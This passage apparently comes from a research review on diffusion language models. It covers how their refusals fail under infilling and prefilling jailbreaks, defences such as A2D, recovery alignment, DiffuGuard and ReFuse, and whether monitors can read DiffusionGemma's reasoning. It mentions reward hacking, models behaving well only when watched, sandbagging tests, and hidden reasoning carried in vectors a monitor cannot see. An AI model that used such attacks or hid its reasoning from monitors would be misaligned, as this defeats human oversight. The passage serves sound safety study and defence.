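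They also developed a signal called Step-Wise Refusal Internal Dynamics, or SRI, which tracks how internal states related to refusal change as a model writes. They found that these states don't fully recover in harmful answers, a failure that isn't visible in the text. SRI Guard, a detector based on the signal, works on kinds of attack it hasn't encountered and adds less than a hundredth of the computing overhead of existing defences. Internal states can therefore help detect harmful answers, but the detector's success doesn't show which sampling method produces fewer of them.

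A sampler's shortcuts can change the refusal rate even when the model's predictions stay the same. Suppose a model should answer a certain request with "I can't" 60% of the time and "Sure, here" 40% of the time. The table shows how three ways of choosing the first two words would turn out:

| Sampling method | "I can't" | "Sure, here" | A mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word at a time, drawn according to probability | 60% | 40% | 0% |
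| Both words at once, drawn according to probability | 36% | 16% | 48% |
| The most likely word each time | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Always taking the most likely token makes this model refuse every time. If the two probabilities were reversed, it would make the model comply every time. This method exaggerates whatever the model already tends to do, so it can make a well-trained model look safer and a badly trained one look less safe. LLaDA's sampler has some of this effect because it keeps the most confident predictions. Autoregressive models can also take the most likely token each time, so the effect isn't specific to diffusion.

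Parallel denoising can sample the first two words of a response at the same time, which often produces a mixed opening such as "Sure, can't". This opening could lead to either a refusal or a harmful answer. DiffusionGemma can still replace it, but LLaDA has to continue from it.

A refusal rate measured with one sampler may therefore not hold for another. Anyone who downloads an open diffusion language model can change how many steps it takes, how many tokens it fixes at once and how randomly it chooses them. DiffusionGemma's model card recommends settings for all of these but doesn't specify which ones Google used in its safety tests.

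## Why do refusals fail during denoising, and can training repair them?

Refusals fail during denoising mainly because the model fits its answer to whatever text is already in place. If that text complies with a harmful request, the model tends to complete the harmful answer rather than refuse. Training can repair much of this weakness. *A2D* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) trained LLaDA to stop wherever harmful text appears, and the success rate of attacks that supply part of the answer fell from 83% to 1.3%.

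### A refusal has to fit the text around it

In ordinary refusal training, the unmasked part of the answer always comes from a refusal, so LLaDA isn't trained to refuse when its answer already contains harmful text.

Bayes' rule shows how much a single word can matter. Suppose a model refuses a certain request 98% of the time and gives a harmful answer 2% of the time. The word "Sure" appears in 80% of the harmful answers but in only 0.1% of the refusals. If "Sure" is already in place, the probability of a harmful answer is:

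$$P(\text{harmful}\mid\text{Sure})=\frac{0.02\times0.8}{0.02\times0.8+0.98\times0.001}\approx0.94$$

The word "Sure" raises the probability of compliance from 2% to 94% without any change to the model, just as fixing the ending of the hiking story changed the likely route. The formula also shows that a repair has to weaken the link between "Sure" and compliance. If training taught the model that 20% of refusals contain "Sure", the probability would be only about 8%.

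Autoregressive models have a similar weakness. If someone starts the answer with a few words of agreement, the model has to continue from them. Qi and colleagues found that safety training changes an autoregressive model's predictions mainly for the first few tokens, a pattern they called shallow alignment. Jeung and colleagues build on this work.

An autoregressive model always continues from a beginning, whereas a masked diffusion model can have fixed text anywhere, including after the gap it is filling. A particular 128-token answer has 128 unfinished beginnings, counting the empty one, but about $3.4\times10^{38}$ combinations of visible and hidden tokens. Training doesn't have to include every combination, because models generalise, but examples that cover only clean beginnings are a poor sample of these combinations.

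Wen and colleagues found that existing safety training fails to protect diffusion language models against attacks that exploit infilling. In tests by Jeung and colleagues, such attacks succeeded against LLaDA and Dream more than 80% of the time. The resistance to ordinary attacks that He and colleagues reported doesn't extend to infilling attacks.

### How little harmful text it takes

Yamabe and Sakuma (2025), in *Toward Safer Diffusion Language Models*, measured what happens after harmful words enter a partly denoised answer. They used the JailbreakBench requests and took the words from harmful answers by a model without safety training. The model under test then finished each 128-token answer, and GPT-4o judged the result.

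LLaDA gave harmful answers to 2% of the requests when no text was inserted. Inserting a single token raised this to 17%, and inserting about 16 tokens raised it to 89%. LLaDA 1.5 behaved almost identically. MMaDA gave harmful answers to 80% of the requests even without inserted text, which left little room for an increase.

The results for large insertions are harder to interpret because, when a quarter of the answer comes from a harmful text, the judge may rate the answer as harmful because of what the researchers inserted as well as what the model added. This is much less of a problem for the single-token result.

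An attacker can exploit the weakness without access to the denoising process. Yamabe and Sakuma tested two versions of a prompt-only attack. The version designed around this weakness succeeded on 58% of requests to LLaDA, compared with 20% for the other. This supports the suspicion that some earlier attacks failed because they were poorly suited to diffusion models.

Recovery alignment trains the model to return to a safe answer after it has started to produce a harmful one. The model receives a harmful request and an answer that already contains some harmful tokens, and it has to finish the answer. A separate reward model scores the result for safety and usefulness, and GRPO makes high-scoring completions more likely. The amount of harmful text increases during training, because a model given too much of it at the start rarely produces a good completion to learn from.

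To test whether the harmful fragments mattered, they also trained a version with the same reward but with every answer fully masked at the start. The table shows the percentage of LLaDA's answers that were harmful.

| Training | Nothing inserted | 1 token | About 8 tokens | About 16 tokens | About 32 tokens | Infilling attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.0 | 17.3 | 68.7 | 88.7 | 96.7 | 92.0 |
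| Same reward, fully masked starts | 1.7 | 7.3 | 49.0 | 76.7 | 92.3 | 82.3 |
| Recovery alignment | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.0 | 8.3 | 50.7 | 35.7 |

This comparison is the best evidence on what causes the failures. The two trained versions share the same architecture, sampler and reward, but differ in whether training included partly harmful answers. Safety training without those answers made little difference once an eighth of the text was harmful.

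Recovery alignment also helped against attacks that supply no part of the answer. It cut PAIR's success rate on LLaDA from 44% to 10%, while training from fully masked starts cut it to 26%. This is plausibly because any harmful answer passes through partly harmful states during generation, which gives the model more chances to recover. The benefit was small against ReNeLLM, which disguises the request. Recovery alignment cut its success rate from 93% to 72%, and training from fully masked starts cut it to 76%.

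The average score on 11 tests of general ability barely changed, rising from 52.2 to 52.6. Some scores fell, including the score on HumanEval, a programming test, which dropped from 22.0 to 17.1. None of these tests measures how often the model refuses harmless requests that look dangerous. Training with too much harmful text led to reward hacking, in which the model produced meaningless answers.

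### Safety training that fades after the first steps

Jeung and colleagues measured how far LLaDA's safety training reaches into an answer. They took 150 harmful requests with harmful answers and revealed each answer one token at a time. At every step, they compared the chat model's prediction for the next token to be revealed, $p$, with the pretrained model's prediction, $q$:

$$D(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_v p(v)\ln\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

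The sum runs over all tokens $v$ in the vocabulary. This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the predictions agree. If the chat model gives a refusal word a probability of 0.9 and the pretrained model gives it 0.1, and the same alternative word has the remaining probability in both models, the divergence is about 1.76.

The divergence was high at first and then fell quickly, whether the tokens appeared from left to right, in order of confidence or at random. After a few harmful tokens, the chat model completed the text much as a model without safety training would. The divergence stayed high after A2D training, so the visible text doesn't force the two models to agree by making the remaining words easy to guess.

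A2D stands for "any-order, any-step defense". It masks random parts of harmful answers and trains the model to put the end-of-text token in every gap. For a prompt $c$ and a partly masked answer $z$ with hidden positions $H$, each example contributes this loss:

$$-\sum_{i\in H}\log p_\theta(y_i^\ast\mid c,z),\qquad y_i^\ast=\begin{cases}\text{end of text}&\text{if the answer is harmful}\\ y_i&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

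$y_i$ is the original token. The training set also contains safe answers to both harmless and harmful requests, so the model doesn't learn to stop every time. Because the masking rate varies over its whole range, the model is trained to stop both early and late in denoising.

An end-of-text token also avoids the problem of coherence, because it can follow almost any text, whereas a written refusal is unlikely in the middle of harmful instructions. The choice of token matters less for safety than training at every position. When the team used the word "the" as the stop signal instead, the infilling attack still succeeded only 3.1% of the time, but the model's MMLU score was 55.7, compared with 63.2 with the end-of-text token.

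The next table compares A2D with ordinary refusal training on LLaDA. The attacks use HarmBench requests, and the mathematics score is the average of results on GSM8K and a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Test | Original | Ordinary refusal training | A2D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 14.6% | 5.0% | 2.1% |
| PAIR | 77.5% | 65.4% | 12.3% |
| ReNeLLM | 56.5% | 41.7% | 16.7% |
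| Answer started for the model | 69.6% | 65.8% | 1.9% |
| Infilling attack | 82.9% | 79.6% | 1.3% |
| Mathematics score | 41.4 | 37.0 | 40.6 |

Ordinary refusal training improved LLaDA's response to plain requests but barely helped when part of the answer was already filled in. A2D training reduced the infilling attack's success rate on Dream from 84% to zero. Even when nearly all of a harmful answer was already in place, Dream with A2D completed none of the answers, while the other training methods failed more than 60% of the time.

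A2D's effect on false refusals depends on the test. It caused no refusals on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. On 70 long prompts of the same kind, A2D lowered LLaDA's compliance rate from 55.7% to 47.1%, or six prompts. Ordinary refusal training instead lowered it to 25.7%. LLaDA 1.5 complied with more of these prompts after A2D. Dream had complied with only 14.3% before A2D, and its total changed by one prompt.

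The program can also refuse without generating anything if the probability of the end-of-text token exceeds 0.9 at the first position in the first denoising step. This check made refusals about six times as fast and wrongly rejected 1.6% of the harmless XSTest prompts. However, a user who receives an empty or truncated answer gets no explanation unless the developer adds one.

### Refusals that appear but don't settle

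A model can give a harmful answer even if it predicted a refusal during denoising. In *Beyond Token Positions*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) examined the predictions that LLaDA and Dream made at each denoising step, including those the sampler discarded. They counted a refusal signal if a refusal word was the most likely token at any of the first 16 positions at any step.

They also tracked the combined probability of all refusal words. They counted a step as active when this probability exceeded a level typical of harmless prompts, and measured the longest unbroken run of active steps before a token settled.

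| Answers | Refusal signal appeared | Refusal word settled | Average longest run, in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, unsafe | 98% | 4.1% | 7.4 |
| LLaDA, safe | 100% | 98% | 21.3 |
| Dream, unsafe | 96% | 2% | 4.9 |
| Dream, safe | 100% | 100% | 18.8 |

Nearly every unsafe answer contained a refusal signal at some point, but in most of them the signal faded before the sampler settled on a refusal word. The gap in the third column is unsurprising, because an answer that settles on "sorry" is usually a refusal. The length of the run is more informative, because it describes the model's predictions before the outcome was fixed.

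The 98% figure may overstate how often LLaDA came close to refusing, because a refusal word has to be the top prediction only once, in a single step, to count. The list of refusal words for Dream also includes "information", "important" and "really", which often appear in compliant answers. Wang and colleagues removed words that were common in harmless answers, but they checked this on programming tasks, whose answers contain little ordinary prose.

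Another experiment made the sampler keep a refusal word if it was the most likely token at a chosen step. This made the pretrained models safer in the first few steps but had little effect after step 8, because a refusal word added late conflicts with text that has already settled.

*DiffuGuard* (Li, Nie and colleagues, 2025) attributes part of the failure to greedy remasking, LLaDA's usual rule of keeping the most confident predictions. When LLaDA received disguised harmful requests, its deeper layers gave high probabilities to refusal words at some positions and to words of agreement at others. The sampler then kept whichever had the higher confidence. Choosing positions at random instead lowered the success rate of such requests by about 10 points but also made the text less fluent.

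Suppose the model gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.50 at one position and "Here" a probability of 0.60 at another. A greedy sampler settles "Here" first every time, and any refusal then has to fit around it. DiffuGuard, the repair by Li and colleagues, adds noise to the ranking:

$$\text{score}_i=(1-\alpha)\,\text{confidence}_i+\alpha R_i$$

$R_i$ is a random number between 0 and 1, and $\alpha$ sets the amount of noise. With $\alpha=0.5$, "Sorry" would rank above "Here" about 40% of the time. The noise decreases steadily to zero over the denoising steps, because early tokens affect safety most and later ones matter more for fluency. Noise can also lower the rank of a refusal word that started with higher confidence, so it helps only when the ranking tends to favour compliance.

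Li and colleagues tested the lasting effect of early tokens by fixing some of them. Fixing words of agreement at the start of the answer raised the rate of harmful answers to plain requests by 77 percentage points. Fixing "Sorry" there instead lowered the success rate of disguised requests by 24 points, and helped much more when done early in denoising than halfway through.

DiffuGuard therefore adds a check after the model generates the first block of text. The check compares the model's internal state for the whole prompt with its state for the underlying request alone. If the two differ too much, DiffuGuard masks part of the block again, forbids the tokens that were there, and has the model fill the gaps again.

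Across four models and six sets of attacks, DiffuGuard reduced the average attack success rate from 47.9% to 27.8%. The paper's headline figure of 14.7% also includes a safety reminder in the prompt, which alone lowered the rate to about 33%. On LLaDA, the noise lowered the success rate of disguised requests only from 24% to 21% and had no effect on the infilling attack, so greedy remasking seems to be a minor cause of failed refusals. The check lowered the infilling attack's success rate from 98% to 52%.

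Li and colleagues found no significant loss of general ability and no marked rise in false refusals with DiffuGuard. In *Beyond the Prompt*, however, Hazimeh, Abdelraheem and colleagues (2026) found that it reduced the infilling attack's success rate on LLaDA only from 97% to 94%, and that it raised refusals of harmless XSTest prompts on Dream from 28% to 49%. One possible reason for the weaker protection is that the check needs a clean copy of the underlying request, which may be hard to recover from an attacker's prompt.

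Wang and colleagues propose a simpler change to the sampler, which fixes a refusal word in place early if its signal is strong, clearly exceeds the signal for agreement and lasts for three steps in a row. The rate of harmful answers to HarmBench requests fell from 28.8% to 23.3% on LLaDA and from 10.0% to 5.3% on Dream. Under the infilling attack, it fell from 40.5% to 34.0% on LLaDA and from 26.5% to 12.8% on Dream. The starting rates are much lower than in the other studies, so only the changes within this study are informative.

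Scores on school mathematics and news classification fell by at most half a point, though neither test contains harmless prompts that look dangerous. The modest gain in safety suggests that many refusal signals were too weak or brief to make the answer safe.

### The beginning of the answer or the middle?

Xie and colleagues argue that safety training should concentrate on the middle of the answer. They traced the order in which LLaDA's answers settle, and also fixed short phrases at different positions in answers to 100 harmful requests. Phrases in the middle led to more harmful answers than phrases at the beginning. When the phrase was at the beginning, LLaDA often agreed briefly and then refused.

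Wang and colleagues found the opposite. A phrase of agreement at the start raised LLaDA's rate of harmful answers from 1.3% to 94%, while the same phrase three quarters of the way through raised it to 30%. In the pretrained model, a refusal phrase also had the most effect at the start.

The difference may come from the wording. Xie and colleagues used phrases of agreement at the start and phrases that continued a set of instructions in the middle, so content changed along with position. Wang and colleagues kept the phrase the same, so their study tests position better. Both studies show that fixed text outside the opening can undermine a refusal.

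Another argument for training the middle of the answer is that attackers have more trouble manipulating it. The adapted GCG attack by Xie and colleagues succeeded 33% of the time when aimed at the first words of LLaDA's answer, but only 2% when aimed at the middle. Because LLaDA tends to write from left to right, a refusal in the middle should be hard to remove. This advantage disappears if an attacker can put text directly into the answer.

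Their method, middle-token safety alignment or MOSA, rewards the model for making a refusal likely somewhere between the 20th and 60th tokens. For a refusal phrase $s^+$ and a harmful phrase $s^-$, the reward is:

$$R=\max_k\ln p_\theta(s^+\text{ at }k)-\max_k\ln p_\theta(s^-\text{ at }k)$$

Here $k$ is the position where the refusal phrase begins. The phrase includes an end-of-sentence token, which limits how much harmful text can follow. A penalty keeps the model close to its original version.

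On average, eight attacks using AdvBench requests succeeded 73% of the time against the original LLaDA, 30% after the same kind of training aimed at the beginning of the response, and 7% after MOSA. In some of the failed attacks, the model began to comply, reached the refusal and then became incoherent. Training took about 12 minutes on two chips. It lowered scores slightly, from 69.8 to 68.3 on GSM8K and from 32.8 to 30.4 on HumanEval. These tests don't measure false refusals, which are a particular concern because the new training examples were all harmful questions.

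MOSA performed much worse when Yamabe and Sakuma tested their own version of it. It lowered PAIR's success rate on LLaDA from 44% to 27%, and the infilling attack's from 92% to 87%. MOSA trains the model from a fully masked answer, so it changes where the refusal should appear without giving the model practice at recovering from harmful text.

### The energy-landscape account

*Why Jailbreaks Succeed in Diffusion Language Models* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes these failures with an analogy from physics, in which safe and harmful answers lie in two valleys separated by a barrier. Safety training makes the answer to a harmful request start in the safe valley. A jailbreak succeeds by starting the answer near the barrier or pushing it across during denoising.

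At each masked position $i$, they compare the probability of refusal words with that of words that signal compliance:

$$\Delta E_i=\ln\frac{P_i(\text{refusal words})}{P_i(\text{compliance words})}$$

The total gap $\Delta E$, which measures how well a refusal fits its surroundings compared with compliance, is the sum over masked positions. If refusal words have a probability of 20% at some position and compliance words 2%, that position contributes 2.3. At 1% and 30%, it contributes −3.4. Because attention runs in both directions, one settled word can lower the contribution of every position still masked, before or after it.

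The account also measures how fast the predictions change between steps, which it calls kinetic energy. If the total gap falls from $+\delta$ to $-\delta$ between times $t_1$ and $t_2$, the kinetic energy $K$ over that period satisfies:

$$K\ge\frac{4\delta^2}{(t_2-t_1)\,M\,G^2}$$

$M$ is the largest number of masked positions during the period, and $G$ is the greatest sensitivity of the gap to changes in the predictions. Doubling $\delta$ quadruples the minimum energy. A jailbreak should therefore show up either in the model's first predictions or as unusually fast changes later.

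Bach and colleagues detect attacks with three measurements, one of the first predictions and two of later changes. They score each by the probability that a random attack ranks above a random harmless prompt, so 0.5 is no better than chance. For plain harmful requests to LLaDA, the measurement of first predictions scores 0.86 in one part of the paper and 0.94 in another. It scores about 0.2 for the infilling attack, because the supplied text hides the usual signs of refusal, while one of the measurements of later changes scores 0.89. Combining all three gives at least 0.83 for every attack they tested on LLaDA and Dream.

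The theory explains why no single measurement catches everything, but it doesn't guarantee detection. The formula sets a minimum for a jailbreak's energy, but a difficult harmless answer can also change quickly. The gap depends on lists of words, so a harmful answer that avoids those words could escape notice. Bach and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only known attacks, and that on LLaDA their method catches fewer attacks when answers exceed 128 tokens. The method doesn't repair a refusal, although a program could use its warning to regenerate the answer or send it to a stronger filter.

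### Detection before any text appears

Denoising can also help defenders because a masked diffusion model, unlike an autoregressive one, computes an internal state for every position in the answer before it settles any token. Hazimeh and colleagues use these states in ReFuse, a detector that leaves the model and its sampler unchanged.

ReFuse has two simple classifiers. One estimates from the model's states for the prompt whether the request is harmful, and the other does the same from its states for the masked answer. The detector then combines their estimates:

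$$s=\lambda\,p_{\text{prompt}}+(1-\lambda)\,p_{\text{answer}}$$

If $s$ reaches a threshold, the program returns a fixed refusal and generates nothing. Each classifier learned from 1,024 harmful and 1,024 harmless requests. The team chose the weight $\lambda$ and the threshold on separate examples to balance missed attacks against false refusals. These are the results for LLaDA:

| Defence | Infilling attack succeeds | ReNeLLM succeeds | Average over nine kinds of test | Harmless XSTest prompts refused |
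|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1% | 100% | 63.3% | 12.2% |
| Prompt classifier | 63.4% | 23.3% | 11.3% | 12.2% |
| Masked-answer classifier | 6.3% | 39.4% | 11.6% | 20.0% |
| ReFuse | 8.6% | 14.4% | 3.3% | 15.6% |

The classifiers detect different attacks. The prompt classifier misses most infilling attacks, while the masked-answer classifier catches nearly all of them but wrongly rejects harmless prompts more often. ReFuse refused fewer than 1% of questions on standard science, mathematics and programming tests.

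It worked less well on Dream, where ReNeLLM still succeeded 87% of the time and refusals of harmless XSTest prompts rose from 28% to 33%. An attacker who knows about the detector might also find prompts that evade it. Even so, the masked positions hold information about harmful requests before the model generates an answer. This fits the finding that refusal signals often appear in answers that turn out unsafe.

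### Is denoising or safety training responsible?

Most of the evidence suggests that refusals fail because of how the models are safety-trained. Recovery alignment and A2D greatly reduced the failures without changing how the models denoise. Training that used only fully masked starts or written refusals did little to stop the infilling attack. Autoregressive models have a related weakness when someone starts their answers for them, so the problem isn't unique to diffusion.

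The order of denoising doesn't seem to be the main cause either. Jeung and colleagues ran LLaDA in five orders, and the infilling attack succeeded between 77% and 84% of the time, including 81% in strict left-to-right order. After A2D training, the attack succeeded at most 1.3% of the time in every order. LLaDA could still attend to fixed text further ahead in all these tests, so the results don't rule out bidirectional attention as a cause.

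Denoising adds to what safety training must cover. An autoregressive model needs to learn to refuse after a harmful beginning, while a diffusion model has to refuse with harmful text on either side of a gap. Plain masked diffusion also can't remove a harmful token once it is unmasked. Safety training designed for left-to-right text therefore suits diffusion models poorly, but its basic fault, which affects autoregressive models too, is that it rarely includes examples of refusing after a harmful answer has begun.

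Some of these repairs are also easier to remove than others. Anyone who downloads an open model can run it without DiffuGuard, ReFuse or a modified sampler. A2D and recovery alignment change the weights, so someone would have to retrain the model to undo them.

All these studies used masked diffusion models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters. DiffusionGemma can replace an accepted token within the current canvas, which might let it recover after writing a compliant word, but this wouldn't help if the software kept an attacker's text fixed. Researchers could start the same harmful answers in DiffusionGemma's denoising and left-to-right modes, before and after recovery training, to measure how much of the weakness remains when both modes use the same weights.

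## Can people still read how a diffusion language model reasons?

People can still mostly read how DiffusionGemma reasons. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall et al., 2026) found that the model's finished text is about as useful to a monitor as that of its autoregressive parent, Gemma 4. The states between its denoising steps are also mostly readable, because they consist largely of guesses at the finished text. It is harder to work out why those guesses change from one step to the next. Other diffusion language models, or DiffusionGemma after much more reinforcement learning, might be less readable.

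### Why people read a model's reasoning

A model's behaviour can look fine even if it is pursuing a bad goal, for example because it behaves well only when watched. Its chain of thought can reveal the goal. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) explain in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that outcome-based reinforcement learning rewards only the final answer, not the reasoning before it. The reasoning may therefore contain things that the reward discourages in the answer, such as an intention to cheat. Models that exploit flaws in their training tasks have written "Let's hack" in their reasoning. A monitor, usually another language model, can flag such lines so that a program blocks the action or a person reviews it.

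Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why models put their reasoning into words. The first is necessity. Within one pass, information in a transformer moves only from earlier layers to later ones. Anything an autoregressive model works out in its last layers can reach the first layers again only as a written token, so a long chain of reasoning has to pass through the text. The second is habit, since models often write out their reasoning even on tasks they could do without it. Habit is less reliable because further training can remove it. Even when a model has to write out its reasoning, the text may leave out the incriminating part, and some dangerous actions may need little reasoning.

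In a diffusion language model, information can also get back to the first layers through the next denoising step, before any of the text is final. The day after Google showed Gemini Diffusion, a newcomer to the online forum LessWrong asked, in *Which AI Safety techniques will be ineffective against diffusion models?*, whether chain-of-thought monitoring would still work or whether the intermediate states would be too incoherent. A commenter guessed that it wouldn't carry over very well. Neither had any test results.

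### What passes from one step to the next

In LLaDA, each denoising step receives only the prompt and the partly masked answer, so a person can read everything that passes between steps. DiffusionGemma passes on two things: the 256 tokens of the current canvas and 256 vectors, or lists of numbers, one for each position. The vector for position $i$ is:

$$s_i=\sum_v p_i(v)\,e_v$$

Here, $p_i(v)$ is the probability that the previous step gave to token $v$ at this position, and $e_v$ is the token's embedding, the vector that represents it inside the model. The sum runs over the whole vocabulary. A small network processes $s_i$, and the model adds the result to the embedding of the token on the canvas. The first step has no earlier predictions, so every $s_i$ is zero.

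Suppose the model gives "cat" a probability of 70% and "dog" 30% at one position. The canvas can show only one token there, and it may be a random one if the sampler rejected the model's choice. The vector is $0.7\,e_{\text{cat}}+0.3\,e_{\text{dog}}$, so the next step also receives information about "dog" that someone reading only the canvas would miss.

A token is one of about 262,000 options, so it carries about 18 bits of information, while a vector can carry far more. In principle, DiffusionGemma could therefore do a long computation across many steps without any of it appearing as text.

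### Measuring the room for hidden reasoning

In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) proposed a way to measure how much a model could compute without showing readable steps. They break its computation into simple operations with at most two inputs, such as adding two numbers. The depth is the number of operations on the longest path from input to output. Adding eight numbers takes seven additions but has a depth of three, because a computer can add four pairs at once, then two pairs, then the last pair.

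The next step is to mark the states that people can read. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path that doesn't pass through a marked state:

$$\text{opaque serial depth}=\max_u\,\text{Depth}(f_u)$$

Here $u$ is any readable state, and $f_u$ is the function that computes it from earlier readable states. Strictly, the depth is that of the shallowest reasonably sized circuit that computes $f_u$. Nobody can find that circuit in practice, so researchers calculate an upper bound from a known circuit.

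In an autoregressive model, every token is readable, so the opaque serial depth is that of a single pass, however long the reasoning. If a model instead passed an unreadable vector through 1,000 steps of reasoning, its depth would be about 1,000 times as great. For DiffusionGemma, the result depends on whether people can read what passes between denoising steps. Engels and colleagues calculated both cases for a text of 256,000 tokens:

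| Model | Upper bound on opaque serial depth | Compared with Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4, 26 billion parameters | 21,235 | 1 |
| DiffusionGemma, states readable | 23,571 | 23,571 / 21,235 = 1.1 |
| DiffusionGemma, states unreadable | 608,016 | 608,016 / 21,235 = 28.6 |

The last row assumes the maximum of 48 denoising steps. DiffusionGemma usually stops after 12 to 16, so its depth would usually be about a third of this, or nine to ten times that of Gemma 4. The count doesn't grow with the number of canvases, because each finished canvas is readable text.

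The absolute numbers are less reliable than the comparison. The calculator counts a sorting operation that both models use only for efficiency, which helps explain why this Gemma 4 model has a higher bound than a larger version with 31 billion parameters, whose bound is 13,750. Opaque serial depth measures only how much hidden reasoning a design allows, and a model may use very little of it.

### Limiting the vectors to a few tokens

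If the vectors carry important hidden information, removing everything except a few likely tokens should make the answers worse. Engels and colleagues tried this at every position and step. One rule kept the eight most likely tokens, and the other kept every token with a probability above 0.03. At most 33 tokens can pass that threshold, because the probabilities add up to 1.

Both rules left the probabilities of the tokens they kept unchanged and spread the remaining probability evenly over the rest of the vocabulary, which erased any information in how it had been distributed. For example, if "cat" has a probability of 70%, "dog" 25% and "fox" 2%, the second rule keeps "cat" and "dog" and spreads the other 5% evenly over everything else, including "fox".

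On tests of programming, competition mathematics and graduate-level science, DiffusionGemma scored as well under either rule as it did with the full vectors, so it doesn't need whatever else the vectors contain for these tasks. Stricter limits tended to lower its scores.

The few remaining tokens could still be a private code, so Engels and colleagues checked what they were. They gave DiffusionGemma 800 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between users and chatbots, and let it write up to 1,024 tokens, or four canvases, for each. They then sorted the likely tokens from all 48 steps into groups:

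- the token that finally appeared at the same position
- a token that finally appeared up to ten positions away
- a token similar in meaning to one of these
- anything else, which they counted as uninterpretable

With the 0.03 threshold, more than 85% of the tokens fell into the first three groups even in the earliest steps. DiffusionGemma therefore mostly passes on guesses about its own finished text. The rule that kept eight tokens left many more unexplained, particularly late in denoising. By then the model is often almost certain of one token, so the other seven have tiny probabilities. These seven are probably noise, but Engels and colleagues could not rule out that they carry hidden reasoning.

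The matching was lenient because each token could match any of 21 positions, so a common word such as "the" would often match by chance. A token that matches the finished text can also have another use before the text is finished. The two tests still support each other, because the 0.03 threshold preserves performance and leaves mostly recognisable tokens.

A later replication, *Does DiffusionGemma do latent reasoning*, found that even a single token per position is nearly enough. With so little information, the model often got stuck repeating one token, but a sampler that allowed 96 steps instead of 48 and accepted tokens more cautiously largely prevented this. Some of the damage from strict limits therefore came from the sampler, not from the loss of hidden reasoning.

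The replication also found rare cases in which the less likely tokens did matter. In one test, the model had to pick a letter and then write the letter three places later in the alphabet. It chose G and J. The researchers raised the probability of H at the first position but kept G as the most likely letter. One step later, the answer changed from J to K, the letter three places after H.

DiffusionGemma also responded to several added letters at once more often than chance. The effect was not significant for multiplication or absolute values. The vectors can therefore support some simple calculations on several possibilities in parallel, though a person could still read them as a list of letters with probabilities.

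### How much a monitor can learn from the finished text

A monitor normally reads only the finished text, so Engels and colleagues also tested how much it reveals. They used the public part of a set of tests that Guan and colleagues introduced in *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025). The tests are of three kinds:

- **Intervention:** the researchers change the prompt, for example by adding a hint to a science question, and the monitor has to detect whether the change influenced the answer.
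- **Process:** the model solves a problem that requires one of a few known theorems, and the monitor looks for evidence that it used one.
- **Outcome:** the model faces a task it can't honestly complete, such as reading a chart that is missing, and the monitor looks for signs that it lied about the result.

The score, called g-mean², rewards a monitor for catching real cases without raising false alarms. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, give the formula for intervention tests, which for a hint becomes:

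$$g=\min\left(1,\frac{F}{R}\right)\sqrt{N_1N_0},\qquad R=\frac{h_1-h_0}{h_1}$$

$h_1$ is the share of answers that match the hint when the prompt contains it, and $h_0$ is the share that match it when the prompt doesn't. $R$ is therefore the share of matching answers that the hint caused. When the hint is present, $F$ is the share of matching answers that the monitor flags, and $N_1$ is the share of non-matching answers that it correctly does not flag. $N_0$ is the share of all answers that it does not flag when there is no hint.

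If a hint raises the share of matching answers from 20% to 50%, $R$ is 0.6. If the monitor flags 48% of the matching answers and correctly leaves 90% of the others unflagged in both conditions, the score is $(0.48/0.6)\times0.9=0.72$. A monitor that flags everything scores zero.

DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4 had similar scores, but only six of the 12 public datasets allowed a comparison. Engels and colleagues excluded five intervention datasets because at least one of the models hardly responded to the change in the prompt. These covered:

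- hints in competition mathematics questions
- advice biased by personal details about the user
- two versions of a test for sycophancy
- deliberately wrong answers to questions about dangerous knowledge, after a threat to delete the model for showing too much of it

They also excluded the only outcome dataset, because DiffusionGemma never misbehaved on it. The six remaining datasets cover hints in science and mathematics questions, one form of sycophancy, and the use of known theorems. None of them tests whether a monitor can catch deliberate deception, so the result is only indirect evidence about detecting bad aims.

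DiffusionGemma also wrote less reasoning than Gemma 4 on every test. Guan and colleagues had found that longer reasoning is generally easier to monitor, so DiffusionGemma's shorter reasoning should have been harder to monitor. Engels and colleagues could not correct for the difference in length, because developers cannot set how long either model's reasoning is.

Writing in blocks may have made DiffusionGemma's reasoning easier to monitor. Its answers on these tests ran over many canvases, so any long argument had to pass through finished, readable text. Reasoning that fits within a single canvas might be much harder to monitor, but the study didn't test this separately.

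### What the finished text leaves out

People can read each state without being able to follow the reasoning. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a diffusion model whose first draft reads "The answer is 8" and whose second reads "The answer is 7". A reader can see that the model's best guess changed, but not why.

Engels and colleagues distinguish variable transparency, the ability to read individual states, from algorithmic transparency, the ability to reconstruct how the model got from one state to the next. In their summary, *How transparent is DiffusionGemma and why it matters*, they conclude that DiffusionGemma still has less algorithmic transparency than a comparable autoregressive model. This is mainly because any token in a canvas can influence any other, so readers can't tell from the order of the tokens which ones led to which.

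Their case studies show what this looks like in practice. They are individual examples, and nobody has measured how often each pattern occurs.

The simplest concerns length. When asked to explain photosynthesis in two sentences, DiffusionGemma was almost certain after one denoising step that everything beyond position 55 would be padding. It had not yet settled most of the words. The finished answer was 50 tokens long. If $p_t(i)$ is the probability of padding at position $i$ after step $t$, the expected length is:

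$$\mathbb{E}_t[\text{length}]=\sum_i\big(1-p_t(i)\big)$$

If five positions have padding probabilities of 0, 0, 0.5, 1 and 1, the expected length is 2.5 tokens. Engels and colleagues varied the number of sentences in the request and found that after one step this estimate closely tracked the final length, and by the third it was almost perfect. Someone who reads only the answer can't tell that its length was largely settled before its content. This is harmless here, but it shows that some decisions about the whole answer come before the words that seem to lead to them.

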